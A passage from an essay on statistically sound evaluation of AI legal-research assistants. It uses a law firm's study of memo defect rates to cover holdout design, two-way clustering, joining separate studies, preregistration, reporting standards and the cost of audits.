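In the example this is 8 − 1 − 2 + 1, or 6 points. The formula includes d, the rate in the unobserved cell, which more data from the other three cells can't supply. The firm has to test that combination or argue from other evidence that the interaction is small.

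The firm does not need to fill the whole grid. If it plans to use the new build in the second office, one study of that combination is more useful than two separate studies, one changing only the build and the other changing only the office.

A vendor that wants to claim its checker works for any new model in any new office needs a combined holdout. Suppose it has data from three lineages in five offices, or 15 combinations. In each round it leaves out one lineage and one office, tunes on the eight combinations that involve neither, and tests on the one that involves both. The other six share either the lineage or the office with the test, so the vendor can't tune on them, but they can help it find out which change caused a loss. The 15 possible rounds still cover only three lineages and five offices.

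### When items and systems are both samples

Suppose an evaluator tests 12 independent systems on the same 200 unrelated questions and wants to estimate how well systems like these do on questions like these. Scores on the same question are related because they all depend on its difficulty, and scores from the same system are related because they all depend on its ability. To support the claim, the evaluator needs to account for both relationships by clustering by both question and system.

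Two-way clustering combines them. With one run per question, the usual formula is:

variance = variance clustered by question + variance clustered by system − variance with every score treated as independent

The subtraction is needed because the first two terms both include the noise in individual scores. Suppose average accuracy is 80%, the systems' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the questions' difficulties have a standard deviation of 20 points.

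| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| All 2,400 scores treated as independent | 0.8 |
| Clustered by question | 1.6 |
| Clustered by system | 1.6 |
| Clustered both ways | 2.1 |

Even with ten times as many questions, the last figure would still be 1.5 points, and no number of questions could bring it below 1.4 with 12 systems. The evaluator should also replace the multiplier of 1.96 with about 2.2 to allow for the small number of systems. With three or four systems, the formula is too unstable to rely on. If the claim is only about the 12 named systems, clustering by question is enough.

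The law firm's comparison of ordinary and altered searches has a similar structure. Each request produces two final memos, and each lawyer reviews memos from many requests. An analysis of the difference between the two conditions therefore has to account for both requests and lawyers.

### Why two sound studies may not join

Many arguments for using a product combine a developer's benchmark result with someone else's study of human review. In Reynolds's example, both results are correct but the conclusion is badly wrong. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the text. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources.

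A manager cannot multiply the 10% of wrong answers by the 1% of missed citations to predict one bad memo in 1,000, because the benchmark does not test searching and the review study counts only fabricated citations. Suppose the application fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests. A fifth of the final memos would then have a serious defect, even though both percentages are correct. Lawyers would not catch these defects in review because nothing in a memo shows that a case is missing, and the review instructions do not require them to search for one.

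The two studies don't connect, because one ends with answers to questions about supplied text and the other starts with drafts from a search application. Reynolds recommends comparing the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the system or workflow, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of these differs, someone has to supply evidence that connects the two studies. The authority lists in the law-firm study provide some of that evidence, since scorers can use them to find missing cases.

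Studies can match on all five points and still give the wrong answer together. Suppose the first study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and the second measures how many defective drafts from those same systems are still defective after review. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

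The sum runs over the possible states of the draft, here defective or sound. For each state, the analyst multiplies the probability of that state at a given benchmark score by the probability of the final outcome given that state and the same score. The analyst then adds the products.

The first study supplies P(D | B). The second usually supplies only P(Z | D), averaged over all the systems. Using that average assumes conditional independence, which means that once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score gives no further information about the final memo. The assumption fails if stronger systems make errors that are harder to see.

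The next table shows how much this can matter. Each system writes the same number of drafts, and review introduces no new defects. Most of the higher-scoring system's defects are omitted cases, while most of the lower-scoring system's are invented citations, which reviewers catch easily.

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 10% | 40% |
| Defective drafts that reviewers correct | 60% | 97.5% |
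| Final defect rate predicted from the average correction rate of 90% | 1% | 4% |
| Actual final defect rate | 4% | 1% |

The prediction ranks the two systems in the wrong order. Larger studies of the same kind would not fix this, because all the averages are already correct. An analyst could repair the prediction from existing data by calculating a correction rate for each type of defect if the review study recorded those types, but not if it published only the 90% figure. Reynolds therefore asks developers and evaluators to keep results for individual items, at least where an auditor can see them.

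### Joining a chain or replacing it

The law-firm study does not show that the developer's benchmark predicts anything about memos, because the firm tested only one system.

This hardly matters for the firm's own decision, because the local study estimates the defect rate directly from the 200 termination-clause requests. That study replaces the longer argument from benchmark to draft to final memo. The benchmark can still help the firm decide which products to test. A useful check is whether the conclusion would stand without the earlier study. Here it would, so citing the benchmark as further support for the 2.35% bound would be a mistake.

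Two studies can also support the same claim separately, without forming a chain. If expert assessments and a benchmark both suggest that a model reasons well about law, their agreement is some further evidence that it does, provided they do not rely on the same questions or judges.

I would usually prefer replacement when the buyer can sample its own work, because it requires fewer assumptions and avoids the question of whether the model has a general ability to reason about law. A developer that sells to thousands of firms can't test the model on each firm's work, so it still needs the chain or has to make a narrower claim.

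Even if the results support the claim, they do not settle whether the firm should use the application. Reynolds compares four policies: no assistant, search suggestions only, drafting with line-by-line review, and drafting with a lighter check. The choice depends on the defect rate, the lawyers' time, and the risk to confidential information. If reviewing a memo line by line takes longer than writing one, the firm may reject the application even though it passed its test.

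### What to write down before opening the holdout

Reynolds proposes a written declaration with 13 fields. The most important ones fit into seven entries, shown here for the claim about termination clauses.

| Entry | What the law firm writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 3% of final memos will have a substantive defect |
| Independent unit | One research request, selected from one client file |
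| Inclusion rule | Requests in English under Ontario law that state the relevant dates and employment facts and ask whether a termination clause is enforceable |
| Conditions | The frozen build, database index, search settings and prompt, with the written review instructions |
| Expected threats | Irrelevant search results, a different request type, new reviewers, a new database index |
| Decision rule | Upper 95% bound below 3% and no citation that leads to nothing, with the rules for a defeated or unresolved claim |
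| Retest triggers | A change of model, index, prompt, office or review procedure, or a serious incident |

The entry for threats should name specific differences that could change the result. An evaluator can build the altered condition from "the search may return similar but irrelevant cases" but can't test "context may vary." The firm should also name who can supply each piece of evidence. Only the developer can say which templates it held out of training, and only the firm can observe how its lawyers review memos. The firm is not ready to test a claim about harm to clients if nobody can observe whether defective memos harm them.

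Even a careful plan leaves some choices open. Scorers may disagree about whether a passage supports a statement, and a request may fall between the firm's two types. The firm should record how it handled such cases and treat any analysis it did not plan as exploratory. A firm could also fill in every field of the form and still run a poor study because its list of authorities was poor. Reynolds acknowledges that nobody has yet compared evaluators who use this kind of audit with those who do not.

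### What reporting standards ask for

Published evaluations often lack much more basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting system that combines benchmark descriptions, evaluation results and model details, and applies it to about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports left out at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from a single organisation, so readers usually could not compare them with anyone else's.

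The framework behind the cards includes preregistration as well as splits and holdouts, but the cards mainly collect information that is likely to appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues leave it to linked preregistration systems to record commitments made before a run. The law firm would therefore put its plan in such a system and link to it from the card. The cards also trace each score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the exact metric. This makes clear which score someone is reporting, but a claim about legal memos also needs a description of the memos.

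*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more direct advice on holdouts. The network, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed the document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* recommends dividing a benchmark into a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. It also recommends calculating in advance how many items the evaluation needs, and describes preregistration as best practice.

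The document has no rule for items that share a source, so an evaluator could follow it and still put two questions from one template on opposite sides of the split. The percentages also need care with grouped data, because a fifth of the 1,000 legal questions is 200 questions, but a fifth of 40 client files is only eight. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size usually matters more. For grouped data, that size should be the number of groups.

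The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes both interpreting results and studying how much AI helps people, so it does not cover most of what the law firm is trying to do.

The American draft guidance AI 800-2 also concerns automated benchmarks. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for claims that do not overgeneralize. Neither account explains which unit evaluators would sample under the draft. NIST's companion report on statistical models comes closer to addressing this, because it distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions.

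Two later NIST drafts are closer to the firm's situation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations around their own objectives. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help people get from AI.

A firm that follows any of this guidance can add two sentences to its report, stating what counts as one independent observation for each claim and how many the study has. The law firm would report 200 client files for each request type, but only one build, one office and one period.

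### Narrowing a claim until it passes

A sceptic could object that verdicts tied to narrow claims are too easy to manipulate. If the application fails on reasonable-notice requests, the firm can look for a subset that happens to have no defects, such as requests from senior employees, and announce that the application works for those.

The objection is valid for results near the limit. Suppose 5 of 200 final memos have a defect, which gives an upper bound of 5.2% and leaves the claim unresolved. The firm then divides the requests in half by some feature unrelated to defects. All five defects have about a 6% chance of falling in the same half. If they do, the other half has no defects in 100 requests and an upper bound of 2.95%, so it passes. If the firm tries 20 unrelated features, it has about a 70% chance of finding at least one half without defects.

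A clear failure is much harder to turn into a pass this way. With 18 defects in 200 requests, a random division would almost never leave a half with no defects, and a subset of fewer than 99 requests can't pass the 3% limit even if it has none. If a firm finds a large defect-free subset, the difference may be real, and the firm should write down the narrower claim and test it on new requests.

Narrowing a claim is legitimate if it is planned in advance. The law firm could state in its plan that if the reasonable-notice claim fails, it will allow only search suggestions for those requests. Reynolds accepts that written plans and independent scrutiny limit the manipulation but do not end it. The remaining claim may also be too narrow to be useful, since a product approved for one kind of request, in one office, until the next update may not be worth buying.

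### What the full design costs

The law-firm study needs 800 authority lists, because two lawyers prepare one for each of the 400 requests. It also needs 800 lawyer reviews and 1,600 scorings, half before review and half after. If each list takes 30 minutes, each review 20 and each scoring 15, the total is about 1,070 hours, excluding time to resolve disagreements and develop prompts. Most firms could not justify that much work for a tool that drafts one-page memos.

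Reynolds answers that the design is an example of what a broad, quantified approval could require, not a minimum for every use. A firm can save most of the time by claiming less. Under the same assumptions, a study that tests only termination clauses, under ordinary conditions, with 100 requests would take about 183 hours. This smaller study can meet the 3% limit only if no final memo has a defect. A product with a true defect rate of 0.5% would pass about 61% of the time, compared with 74% of the time with 200 requests.

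The firm could also accept a weaker bound where a mistake would do little harm.

| Requests with no defects | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 99 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A lighter programme might combine a small audit of closed files with a shadow phase, in which the application drafts memos alongside ordinary work but nobody uses them. The firm would also log incidents after it starts using the product. Auditors can compare memos with the authorities already on file, which takes less work than preparing new lists but will miss any case that the original lawyer missed. Reynolds would let such evidence support only a conditional approval, with missing authorities and rare failures recorded as unresolved.

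Later tests should cost less than the first. When the vendor changes the model, the firm needs new drafts, reviews and scores, but it can keep its inclusion rule, scoring rubric and any authority lists that are still current. If the vendor changes the model every month without notice, even these tests may cost more than the application saves, and the firm would do better to choose a product whose build it can freeze.
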